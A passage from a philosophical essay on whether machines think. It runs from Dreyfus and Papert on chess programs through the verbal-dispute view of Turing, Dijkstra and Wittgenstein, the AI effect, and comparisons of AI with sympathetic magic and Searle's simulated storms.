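One objection is that the player may have been counting out unconsciously before he noticed the rook. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting were fast and accurate, it should have continued until it found the best move. If it wasn't, the player would gain nothing by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He admitted that this was not a proof. A third possibility is that a quick, rough process picks out a few candidates for a slower one to check, as chess programs of the 1960s already did with a routine that selected plausible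 moves.

Dreyfus also expected programs to fail wherever there were too many possibilities to count and a player needed a sense of the whole position. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, then arranged for him to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with his 1965 remark as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

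Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether Dreyfus would count the chess program MacHack as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because MacHack was not world champion or didn't think like a person, he had no reason to call researchers deluded when they hoped only for ordinary competence. If he said yes, his way of finding the limits of computers had already failed once, and nobody could tell when to trust it.

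Papert also warned against judging machines by introspection. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign that his retina was a mosaic of separate cells. Similarly, we can learn little about how the brain takes in a whole position from how it feels to do so, and even less about how a machine would have to do it. Samuel's draughts program had shown that a simple procedure can sometimes match what seems to be holistic judgement in people.

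Papert was right about what programs would be able to do. They eventually surpassed every human player by counting out, with better evaluation and much faster computers. But MacHack's win did not show that it zeroed in on anything, and Papert deliberately left aside whether a chess machine would resemble us inwardly. Dreyfus could therefore have conceded everything about performance and still maintained that the program and the master were doing different things.

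He also did not believe that only people could think. He objected to machines that worked by applying explicit rules to symbols, and by 1992 he was welcoming neural networks, which learn from examples instead. Today's chess engines combine a network's judgement with counting out moves. How closely that judgement resembles a master's depends on what the network has learned to compute, which researchers can now partly examine.

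### What makes a process the right kind

Block says only that his machine's processing lacks "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could say more, but points out that we don't need a better definition of life to reject one that makes paper clips alive. His account is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but not to determine whether Stockfish or Claude has the right kind of process.

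One possible standard is that a thinker's inner process must resemble a person's, but this would exclude Block's Martians, whose minds work differently from ours. Block rules out one kind of process but does not require all thinkers to work the same way.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon suggested a better standard when they wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. A thinker manages with a small amount of machinery where a table would need an entry for every case. Daniel Dennett proposed adding this condition to the behavioural definition of intelligence, but Block replied that doing so would concede that the inner process matters. The condition is also ambiguous. If a thinker must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our methods may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a table that saved space cleverly might qualify.

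Endgame tables show why compression is not enough for thinking. *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, by Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, compares several ways of storing the same results, including decision trees, which replace separate entries with a series of tests on the position. The existing Syzygy format was the most compact, but nobody would say that storing a table in a smaller file makes it think. El Ajedrecista's six rules replaced many thousands of entries, and they are not a convincing case of thinking either.

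Generality is a third possibility. A search program can choose a move in any legal position, while a seven-piece tablebase covers only positions with seven pieces or fewer. But a calculator is general in this sense too, since it can add numbers that nobody has added before. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, distinguished formal intelligence, which works in closed systems such as chess, from common sense, which has to cope when anything might be relevant. He thought that Deep Blue had formal intelligence but no common sense, and that machines might need centuries to acquire it. Language models have made a good deal of progress with common sense in less than thirty years.

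The most promising standard is whether the process represents its subject and uses that representation. A search program represents the board as numbers and uses them to choose moves. If a fault put a bishop on the wrong square in its memory, it would choose moves suited to the wrong position. Block's machine might contain the sentence "Paris is in France" in thousands of stored conversations, but it has no single record of the fact that it could use both to answer a geography question and to plan a journey.

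This standard explains why the table seems mindless, and it doesn't require anything to think as people do. But a calculator also represents numbers and combines them, so the standard's defenders face the same choice as Simon's. They can accept that a calculator thinks a little, or they can also require breadth, which here would mean using the same representations for many purposes. Stockfish hardly does this.

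### The argument from "just"

Critics who appeal to the inner process often say that Deep Blue was "just" searching, or that a language model is "just" matching patterns or predicting the next word. They argue that these activities are not thinking, so a program that does nothing else does not think. But a description can be true and complete at one level and still leave room for another description at a different level. For example, people think even though a single neuron, as McDermott pointed out, shows no intelligence.

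Van Gelder concluded that Deep Blue was thinking about its moves. At one level it blindly followed an algorithm, but at another the algorithm contained rules of thumb about chess that guided the search towards promising lines. The existence of two levels doesn't prove that Deep Blue was thinking, since a washing machine can also be described at two levels, but it does mean that we can't rule out thinking just because the machine is blind at the lower level.

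Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested what language models can do with patterns alone. They replaced most of the meaningful words in a text with random nonsense, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing". They asked models to translate the result into English. In one passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

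The models had not simply memorised these texts. One was a sports article that the researchers tested on the day it appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified its subject as American football and a one-year contract for $12 million, but got the teams wrong. Another was an online post by someone asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a first version about the flavouring MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

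The paper presents selected examples, which can't establish how often models succeed but do show that "pattern matching" covers very different abilities. ELIZA matched a keyword to a canned reply, while these models combined many weak clues to recover the subject of a text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of real intelligence and that people rely on it too. For example, adults who can correctly define an even number still sometimes think 798 is odd.

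In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that dismissing AI as "just predicting the next word" confuses what shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, developers train a network by rewarding good predictions, and the network can develop whatever internal processes help it predict.

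His example comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions. It then compares this count with the line's expected length by, in effect, rotating such curves. The output is only a prediction, but the network has to count and compare to produce it.

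Alexander goes further and says that, at the level of thoughts, both people and AIs are doing good, normal thinking. His analogy with evolution shows only that we can't infer from the training goal what kind of process the training has produced. It can't establish that the process is thinking, because evolution also produced oak trees, which don't think.

### When a low-level description rules out thinking

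Critics can reply that some low-level descriptions do seem to rule out thinking. Once we know that Block's machine just looks up its replies, we don't expect to find it reasoning at some higher level. If just looking up replies is a good reason to deny that a machine thinks, just predicting the next word might be one too.

These descriptions differ in how much of the process from question to answer they cover. Calling a machine "just transistors" describes its materials, and calling it a next-word predictor describes its task. Many different processes could perform that task, such as looking up the next word in a giant table, or a person reading half a sentence and guessing the rest. "It looks up the reply" describes the whole process, which has no intermediate steps where reasoning could take place.

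"Just searching" also describes how a program reaches its move, though the process is less simple. The phrase implies that, unlike Dreyfus's master, a program that only searches doesn't see at a glance what matters. But searching involves comparing what would happen after different moves, and people do that too when they think about chess.

On this view, whether a language model is thinking may vary from one question to the next. A model might recite a famous proof that appeared hundreds of times in its training text, but have to work out the proof of an unfamiliar lemma. The claim that it is just retrieving an answer might then be true only of the famous proof.

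## The view that the dispute is about the word "thinking"

Suppose researchers could trace every answer a language model gives and say which ones it recited and which it worked out. Some philosophers and computer scientists believe that nothing would then be left to discover, and we would only have to choose whether to call what the program does "thinking".

The American philosopher William James described a dispute of this kind in *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Both sides agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so more observation would not settle the dispute.

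### Turing's prediction about the word

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but he predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. The word "computer" was already changing in this way. It had originally meant a person doing sums on paper, but in the same paper Turing had to write "human computer" to convey that meaning.

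Halpern, in The New Atlantis, accuses Turing of a "glaring contradiction". Turing refused to settle whether machines can think by common usage, because that would mean taking a Gallup poll, which he called absurd, yet he appealed to the usage he expected fifty years later. But Turing offered this prediction only as a conjecture, and he never argued that machines would think because people said they did. He could consistently believe that the question had no clear meaning in 1950 and that it would acquire one.

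Turing did not fully support the verbal view, however. He expected opinion to change as well as vocabulary, and he answered nine objections to thinking machines, including the objection that a machine cannot do anything new. He would have had no reason to argue about that if the dispute had been only about a word.

Halpern also says that the prediction failed. He thinks people who say a computer is "trying" to do something know they are speaking figuratively, and that a traveller whose hotel booking has vanished would say "thinking machine" only sarcastically. He was right about the year 2000. When Simon said in 1995 that computers were already thinking, plenty of people contradicted him.

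Usage has since moved towards what Turing predicted. By 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI offered models or settings with "thinking" in the name. This is weak evidence of what people believe, because users can read the label as casually as they read "memory" on a box of computer parts.

Researchers have asked people more often about whether AI feels than about whether it thinks. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, about one in five US adults said that some AI systems were already sentient, or able to have feelings. Respondents rated current AI considerably higher for thinking analytically than for having emotions. The same year, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds allowed at least some possibility that it had conscious experience. Both surveys are now old for this field,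 and someone who gives a program a middling score for "thinking analytically" might never say unprompted that it thinks. Still, the results suggest that many people separate thinking from feeling, as most philosophers do.

### Submarines, robots and dolls

The best-known statement of the verbal view comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In a conference talk, *The threats to computing science*, Dijkstra (1984) said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant" as whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but if they started saying so, an engineer who knows how a submarine moves would learn nothing more about it.

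But Dijkstra used the word "relevant" in a complaint about his colleagues' priorities. He wanted them to work out which mechanisms they could design without getting lost in complexity of their own making. The question of whether machines can think could be irrelevant to that task and still have a factual answer.

Dijkstra came closer to the verbal view in a later talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. He called computers a radical novelty and observed that people plan for the future "in yesterday's vocabulary", using words that got their meanings from past experience. "Think" got its meaning when everyone who played chess or proved theorems also ate, slept and talked. Speakers never had to decide which of these abilities mattered, so past usage may not cover a program that has only one of them.

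In a remark that Quotewise reproduces, the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly compares asking whether a computer is playing chess or translating Chinese to asking whether robots can murder. He calls these questions "of decision, not fact", and the decision is whether to extend an ordinary word by metaphor. His description fits the earlier disagreement between Halpern and Gelernter well. Halpern says that Deep Blue did not play chess at all, while Gelernter says that it played better than any machine before it. They agree about how it chose its moves, and they would not predict different results for its next game.

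In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone exclaiming that a machine surely can't think, and asks whether this is an empirical statement. He answers that it isn't, because we say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits, and advises the reader to treat the word "think" as a tool.

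On Wittgenstein's account, someone who says that a washing machine can't think is showing how people use the word "think", not reporting a discovery about washing machines. People use the word for human beings and anything sufficiently like them, which doesn't exclude every machine. Stockfish is hardly like a human being at all. Claude is like one in conversation but has no face or body, and Wittgenstein doesn't say how much conversational or physical likeness should count.

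### Minsky's refusal to define "understand"

The verbal view applies to understanding as well. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, discusses STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in the 1960s to solve algebra problems stated in English. In one of them, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father. In two years Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. With U for the uncle, F for the father and B for Bill, a solver has to extract these equations:

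U = 2F

F + 2 = 3(B + 2)

U + F + B = 92

Bill is therefore 8, his father 28 and the uncle 56. Schoolchildren find the equations harder to set up than to solve, and setting them up seems to require understanding the words. STUDENT set them up with a couple of hundred tricks. It usually treated "is" as "equals", and nothing in the program connected "age" with time.

Minsky asked why anyone should bother to decide whether the program STUDENT understood the words. He felt no obligation to define "understand" just because others had been trying to for thousands of years. Perhaps a few hundred tricks are too few to capture meaning, but he wondered whether a few hundred thousand might be enough.

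Minsky notes in a footnote that with one equation fewer, STUDENT would have assumed that "Bill's father's uncle" and "Bill's father" meant the same thing, because the phrases look alike. A child who knows what an uncle is would not make that mistake. So people who say that STUDENT didn't understand the problem are partly predicting that it will fail on slightly different ones, which is why the question keeps coming up. Minsky could reply that we should make the prediction directly and drop the word "understand". Even if we did, the prediction would still be true or false, so the people who argued over the word were arguing partly about a fact.

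Others choose whichever answer is more useful. The computer scientist Peter Wegner, whom Halpern quotes, wrote in 1987 that we can say either that computers understand or that they don't, depending on what we mean by "understand". He preferred to say that they do because he found that a more exciting starting point for research. That might be a good reason for researchers, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a program's advice.

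### The AI effect

People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, found it throughout the field's history, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as just computation as soon as they understand it. Martha Pollack, a computer scientist quoted in The New Atlantis, said that she and her colleagues also came to view a solution as "just another computer system" once they had solved the problem.

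Turing had noticed an early form of the effect. When critics claimed that no machine could ever do a particular thing, describing a method by which a machine might do it made little impression on them. They thought that any such method must be "rather base" because it was mechanical.

Douglas Hofstadter, who defended the systems reply against Searle, publicly changed his mind about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov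 a deep thinker, but had concluded that it was possible to play chess without deep thinking.

Two common explanations for such revisions have opposite implications for the verbal view. If people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, then "thinking" has no fixed standard, and saying that a machine doesn't think is more like a decision than a finding. But if people are learning that a task never required what they thought it did, the word can keep the same meaning while their beliefs about the task change. Hofstadter had been wrong about chess, but he seems to have meant the same thing by "thought" in 1979 and in 1996.

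### Pride or discovery

Turing would have recognised the first explanation. He wrote that we like to believe people are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals feel this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do. He thought the feeling too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. Minsky similarly thought that people have deep reasons for wanting the self to be unique and inexplicable.

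Minsky also describes a case that looks like pride. In 1964 his student T. G. Evans finished a program that solved analogy problems about geometric figures. Critics had assumed that computers could do only logical or numerical work. According to Minsky, some of them now seemed to argue that reasoning by analogy couldn't be so important if a machine could do it. Minsky was not a neutral witness, but if he reports them fairly, their only reason for deciding that the task mattered less was that a machine had done it.

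Yet he also gives some of the best evidence for the second explanation. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that earned an A on an MIT calculus exam using only about a hundred facts. Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote a program that needed about a thousand facts to stack toy blocks and put them in boxes. Nobody had expected a child's game to take ten times as much knowledge as university mathematics. People who then saw calculus as a weaker sign of intelligence had learned how little knowledge it requires.

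An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show people correct solutions along with a description of the method, and say that a person produced them in some cases and a program in others. Pride or prejudice would be the likelier cause if people withdrew credit only from the program, whereas people who withdrew it from both would be judging the method. The method seems to matter at least sometimes, since people stop admiring Block's Jones, who is human, once they learn that he copies grandmasters' moves.

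A second test is to ask people in advance what other abilities a program would need to do the task. Hofstadter in effect answered this for chess in 1979, and Deep Blue had none of the other abilities he expected. This gave him a good reason to revise his view, apart from any wish to protect human dignity. Critics of language models can't reuse this reason, because Claude can both discuss poetry and prove theorems. They could still argue that conversation needs less thought than we supposed, as ELIZA showed for some very simple conversations. But they would have to explain what they have learned about how the models converse, not merely point out that a machine can now do it.

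Both explanations may be true of the same person. For chess, at least, discovery is the better explanation, which counts against the view that everyone was arguing only about a word.

### Questions that only look verbal

The old argument over whether whales are fish was partly about a fact: which animals whales are closely related to. It looks like an argument about a word because people who disagreed could still agree that whales live in the sea and have fins. But biologists found that whales breathe air, suckle their young and descend from land mammals. Grouping whales with mammals lets us predict things that grouping them with cod does not, such as what their hearts and inner ears are like.

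Chomsky would say that this tells us little about the ordinary word. In a 1992 passage reproduced in *Chomsky 1992 (part 1)*, a linguist's commentary, he argues that scientific categories need not match common-sense ones. A physicist studying a pile of sand does not ask how people use "solid" and "liquid", and biochemists need not find the point between simple gases and bacteria at which the "essence of life" appears. He says the everyday meaning of "fish" makes no difference to science either. Biology supports him to some extent. Salmon are more closely related to whales than to sharks, so any group based on common descent that includes salmon and sharks must also include whales.

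Research on minds and programs might show that brains and chess engines compare the consequences of possible actions through one kind of process with many shared features, which would be a good reason to use one word for it. Or it might show that "thinking" covers a dozen unrelated processes, and then scientists could study them separately and stop asking which programs think. The verbal view is right that a dictionary couldn't settle the question, but there could still be something to discover.

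Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* objects that people use the comparison between thinking machines and swimming submarines to dismiss any further debate about what a machine is really doing. We don't need to settle whether submarines swim, because we know how they move. We know much less about how a language model arrives at an answer, and agreeing on whether to call it "thinking" would not explain it.

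The philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing such disputes by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Halpern and Gelernter would have little left to argue about if neither could say "play chess". But Searle and his critics would still disagree without the word "understand", because he denies that running a program is enough to make its symbols about anything, and some of his critics think it is enough. Dreyfus's low expectations of chess programs could be stated without any disputed word, and they turned out to be wrong.

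Even when a question is only about the meaning of a word, someone may have to answer it. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because state law required fish oil to be inspected for a fee. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish. The jury found that they were fish for the purposes of the law, and the legislature later exempted whale oil. The jurors could reach a sensible verdict without settling the biology because the case was about what a trading rule covered.

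Choosing a definition often doesn't settle questions about programs. A company that asks whether a code generator understands its payroll system probably wants to know whether the generator will cope when the tax rules change. Redefining "understand" will not prevent the program from failing. Chomsky's murdering robot is similar. Legislators could extend the word "murder" to robots, but a court that applied the ordinary requirement of intent would still have to ask whether this one had intended to kill.

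Moral standing is an even harder problem for the verbal view. If a program can suffer, it suffers whether or not we say that it thinks. Supporters can answer that their claim is only about thinking, and that consciousness is a separate question. But then knowing what a program does and how it works may not tell us everything that matters about it, unless those facts also determine whether it feels anything. Turing acknowledged some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think we needed to solve it to answer his question about the imitation game. Someone deciding whether it is wrong to mistreat a machine might need to solve it.

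## Mock thunder and sympathetic magic: whether an imitation of thought can be thought

People who doubt that Claude thinks often say that it only imitates thinking. Those who judge by performance will answer that a good enough imitation of thinking is thinking. Those who regard the programs as tools will say that no imitation could be thinking, and those who consider the dispute verbal will find "imitation" no clearer than "thinking". Those who judge by the inner process will ask what the program has copied, because it might reproduce the results of thought without copying how people reach them. Old rain-making ceremonies are a simple case of copying results.

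### Beating a kettle to bring rain

In *The Golden Bough*, first published in 1890, the Scottish anthropologist James Frazer described how villagers near Dorpat (now Tartu, in Estonia) tried to end a drought. Three men climbed fir trees in a sacred grove. One hammered on a kettle or a small cask to imitate thunder, and another knocked burning sticks together to make sparks like lightning. The third sprinkled water around with a bunch of twigs.

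Frazer explained such ceremonies by what he called the Law of Similarity, which holds that like produces like. In the chapter *Sympathetic Magic*, he wrote that a magician who believes in this law expects to produce any effect he wants by imitating it. A second principle, the Law of Contact, holds that things that once touched go on affecting each other at a distance. Frazer called magic based on either law sympathetic magic. He thought the mistake in magic based on similarity is to assume that "things which resemble each other are the same".

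Frazer found other examples of mock thunder. His notes to *The Magical Control of the Weather* mention pagan Swedes who imitated thunder with large bronze hammers, perhaps as a rain charm. Salmoneus, a legendary king in Greece, dragged bronze kettles behind his chariot and threw torches for lightning. He wanted people to take him for Zeus and offer him sacrifices, but Zeus killed him with a real thunderbolt. Unlike Salmoneus, who was an impostor, the men near Dorpat sincerely hoped to bring rain. Critics accuse the makers of AI both of imposture and of misplaced faith in imitation, but only the second accusation raises a question about what an imitation can do.

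A sceptic about thinking machines could turn the kettle into an argument:

1. Thunder is an effect of a storm, and so is rain.
2. Beating a kettle reproduces the noise without the storm, so it brings no rain.
3. In people, good chess moves, proofs and working code are effects of thought.
4. A program that produces them has therefore reproduced the effects of thought without the thought.

The last step goes too far. The kettle shows that people can sometimes reproduce an effect without its usual cause, so good moves alone don't prove that a chess program thinks, but they don't prove that it isn't thinking either. Halpern draws only the weaker conclusion in The New Atlantis, where he says that some results we can usually get only by thinking can be obtained without it. We know that the kettle brings no rain because we can hold out a hand and feel that it is dry, but the two sides disagree about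 what test would show whether a chess program thinks.

### Comparisons between AI and magic

A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, an email forum, compares AI with rituals of this kind. The contributor mentions rain dances, restarting a computer to fix Windows and, more recently, building an enormous machine to process text statistically in the hope of getting human-level intelligence. The contributor thinks that people then see intelligence where there is none.

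*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, quotes someone who calls AI a mimic that has learned which words go together, "like a cargo cult". The term usually refers to Pacific islanders who are said to have built imitation runways and planes after the Second World War, hoping to bring back the supplies military aircraft had delivered.

McDermott, who later defended Deep Blue, accused his own field of something similar. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his 1981 remark that researchers couldn't help hastening the arrival of robots "with magic incantations". One habit he had in mind was naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" before it understood anything. The label might impress the programmer, but it doesn't change what the program can do.

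Some comparisons between AI and magic don't concern imitation. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Magic?*, the anthropologists Thomas and Veldhuis argue that both manipulate symbols to change the world. They compare algorithms that advise judges with an oracle of the Zande people of Central Africa, who fed poison to a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer to a question of justice. The comparison may be a good warning about trusting obscure procedures, but it has little bearing on whether a program thinks, since an obscure procedure might involve thinking.

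The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Failure by Analogy* (2008), saw the Law of Similarity in the expectation that neural networks would be intelligent because brains are networks too. He thought the networks of the time resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Neural networks have since become essential to the strongest chess engines, provers and code generators, but their success doesn't make resemblance to the brain a good reason to have expected it.

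Yudkowsky also remarked that a circuit board can add whether or not its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. It would go on adding if every abacus on Earth vanished. If the same holds for thought, a program's resemblance to a person doesn't determine whether it thinks, and neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can use it to settle the question.

### Thunder as the voice of a god

Another argument against thinking machines also starts from thunder, which many peoples heard as the voice or weapon of a god. The Greeks regarded rain as the water of Zeus, and *Zeus identified with rain*, from A. B. Cook's study of the god, cites a line in which Euripides calls it "Zeus-drops". According to the argument, people today hear a mind behind Claude's answers because they don't know how it produces them, and they will stop hearing one once they know, as people stopped hearing a god in thunder.

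Aristophanes joked about this kind of explanation in his comedy *The Clouds*, first performed in 423 BC. His Socrates tells an old farmer that there is no Zeus and that clouds thunder by bumping into each other when they are full of water. When the farmer asks who makes the clouds move, Socrates says that a whirl does. The farmer accepts the new cause but still expects someone to be in charge, so he concludes that Whirl has thrown Zeus out and is now king.

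In the modern explanation, lightning heats the air along its path so quickly that the air expands in a shock wave, which we hear as thunder. No god is involved, but the thunder is still real, and having a physical cause doesn't make it an illusion.

So it matters whether a program's thinking is like Zeus, the supposed cause of thunder, or like the thunder itself. Once the air was enough to explain the noise, there was no need to suppose that a god made it. If someone believed that a little person inside Deep Blue chose its moves, the machine's log would make that person unnecessary in the same way. But if thinking about a move consists in comparing its consequences with those of other moves, the log describes the thinking and gives no reason to deny it. Likewise, a complete account of the neurons involved in a human thought might remove the need for a soul to explain it, but the person would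 still have been thinking.

This doesn't prove that the program thinks. Explaining thunder didn't make people doubt that it was real, because everyone could hear it, whatever they believed about Zeus. Everyone can also observe a chess program's moves, and explaining how the program works won't make anyone doubt that it made them. But people disagree about whether there was any thinking to explain.

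### Simulated storms and hurricanes

A kettle copies one effect of a storm but nothing of how the storm works. A weather simulation copies much more. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores numbers for the pressure, temperature, moisture and wind in each. It then repeatedly calculates how each box affects its neighbours, so that a storm can grow from the numbers much as a real one grows from moving air. Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm is therefore stronger than the one with the kettle, because the simulation also reproduces the pattern of the process and still produces no rain.

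In 1980 Searle compared a computer simulation of understanding to a simulated fire, which burns nothing down. He thought that anyone who expected such a simulation to understand anything was confusing simulation with duplication. He applied this even to a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man follows instructions for turning the valves, and the right Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view they reproduce the pattern of firing but lack the brain's power to produce understanding.

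In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says that a computer could obviously simulate a brain, just as it can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or the pattern of flights over Latin America.

In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), Hofstadter has three students argue about a simulated storm. Chris, a physics student, observes that a computer simulating a hurricane doesn't flood the machine room. Sandy, a philosophy student, answers that a detailed enough simulation could include simulated people, and the hurricane would drench them. An outsider would need "computational glasses" to see it, meaning the ability to interpret the contents of the computer's memory. Chris replies that with suitable glasses one could call anything a hurricane.

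Chris has the stronger argument in this exchange. Sandy's simulated people could experience the rain only if simulated people can have experiences at all, which anyone who accepts Searle's argument denies. Sandy later admits that calling a simulated hurricane a hurricane is rather silly.

Sandy does better by asking whether the calculations that computers do are fake too. Pat, a biology student who has insisted that a simulation is only ever a simulation, concedes that they are "not exactly fake", because the answers are right, but adds that a cash register doesn't understand what it is doing. Sandy agrees that it lacks the feeling a child has when doing sums, but asks whether that feeling is part of calculating. If it were, a program might also have to get careless and doodle in the margin to count as really calculating.

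### Which simulations are the real thing

Pat's concession suggests going through some cases and asking of each whether a simulation of it is an instance of it.

| Case | What the simulation produces | Is it an instance? |
|---|---|---|
| A storm | Figures for wind and rainfall | No, because nothing gets wet |
| Digestion | Figures for how fast starch breaks down | No, because nobody gets any nourishment |
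| Addition | A sum | Yes |
| A chess win | Legal moves that end in checkmate | Yes, if there is a real opponent |
| A proof | Steps leading to a theorem | Yes, if every step follows |
| A tune | Notes with the right pitch and length | Yes, at least when a loudspeaker plays them |

Addition is the clearest positive case. A phone app can simulate an old pocket calculator down to its individual circuits. If the app adds up a restaurant bill, the total is correct, and nobody would call it simulated.

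A person who loses to a chess program has really lost. But if a computer simulates the 1972 world championship match and Boris Spassky beats Bobby Fischer in the simulation, Spassky doesn't get his title back. The simulation may contain genuine games of chess, but it isn't the match the two men played in Reykjavik.

With proofs, a resemblance can fail in a different way. A language model can write a page that sounds like a mathematician's work but contains a gap. The page then imitates a proof without being one. If the model fills the gap, the page is a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. The kettle is like the page with the gap, since it has only the sound.

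Simulations keep the pattern of a thing, meaning how its parts relate and change, but not its material. A tune played on a synthesiser is the same tune a violinist would play, because a tune is a pattern of notes. But rain has to be water and digestion has to break down food, so reproducing their pattern alone isn't enough. The model stomachs that food scientists build do digest food, because they churn it with acid and enzymes and so reproduce the chemistry.

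Whether something is real or fake can depend on its origin as well as its pattern and material. Dennett pointed out that even a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour, a famous Bordeaux wine, would be a fake because the real wine has to come from a particular vineyard, while vodka is real vodka whoever makes it. Halpern seems to treat chess like the wine when he says that Deep Blue didn't play it at all, because the game began as a test of human abilities. But if thinking depended on human origins, Block's Martians couldn't think, however rich their inner lives were.

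### Whether thinking is more like addition or like rain

If thinking is like addition, a program that reproduces the right pattern is thinking, even if it is a simulation. If thinking is like rain, the pattern isn't enough. A perfect simulation of a mathematician could predict exactly what the mathematician would write next, but it wouldn't be thinking, just as a weather forecast doesn't produce rain. On either view, the program must reproduce the pattern of the thinking itself, so a table that stored only the mathematician's answers wouldn't be thinking.

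Hofstadter's Sandy thinks that thought is an abstract pattern, and argues that the pattern must matter rather than the medium because billions of physically different brains can all think. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because human brains are all made of the same sort of cells. Storms also differ a great deal, but every storm that brings rain contains water.

A better reason comes from what thinking does. Someone who infers Q from "P or Q" and "not-P" has reasoned validly, and the inference would be just as valid if a Martian with no neurons had made it. When thinking means working out what to do or believe from what one represents, the working out seems very like addition, which is the same process whatever carries it out. It is less obvious that representing is like addition, because a thought about Paris may need some connection with the real Paris that a pattern inside a machine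 might lack.

Searle takes the opposite view. He regards thoughts as products of the brain's biology, and says that whether other materials could produce them is a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. This view is coherent, but the simulated rainstorm only illustrates it. Comparing thinking to rain can't show that thinking depends on material, because anyone who thinks it is more like addition will reject the comparison. Searle has to return to the Chinese Room for support.

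Searle also answers the addition case, arguing that what a calculator does isn't intrinsically addition. Suppose a circuit outputs 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If engineers let 7 volts stand for 1 and 4 volts for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, an operation called AND. If they swap the labels, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the same circuit performs OR. The voltages don't determine which operation it is. Searle concludes that a physical process is a computation only relative to someone who interprets it, and that even the wall behind him could count as running a word processor under some description.

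Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, such as one requiring the right causal relations between a program's states, but he still thinks the interpretation comes from outside. Yet a circuit's effects don't depend on how we label its states. An autopilot may combine two readings and steer a boat away from rocks while everyone on board is asleep. However we describe its circuits, the boat misses the rocks because of how their states affect one another. Searle can call this mere physics, but his opponents can reply that a pattern with such effects is real whatever we call its parts.

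A person might also compare thinking with addition, which a computer really performs when it simulates it, and feeling with rain, which a computer can simulate without making anything wet. Searle rejects this division, saying that love and pain are neither harder nor easier for a computer than cognition. But it is easier to believe that a simulated inference is an inference than that a simulated headache is painful.

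### The kettle brings no rain, but the program wins

Villagers near Dorpat beat a kettle to imitate thunder but got no rain, and the imitation planes of the cargo cults brought nothing. Deep Blue, however, beat Kasparov as its designers wanted, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. These programs make real moves and real proofs, so they have either whatever it takes to win at chess or prove a theorem, or something else that achieves the same result.

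The programs could still succeed without thinking. A farmer who pumps water from a river onto a dry field gets what the rain-makers wanted without a storm. In Gelernter's view, Deep Blue is like the pump because it gets the results of thought by another route. The pump is a better comparison for a sceptic than the kettle because it allows for the program's success. But we know pumped water isn't rain because we agree that rain falls from clouds, and we have no similar agreement about where a chess move has to come from to count as the result of thought.

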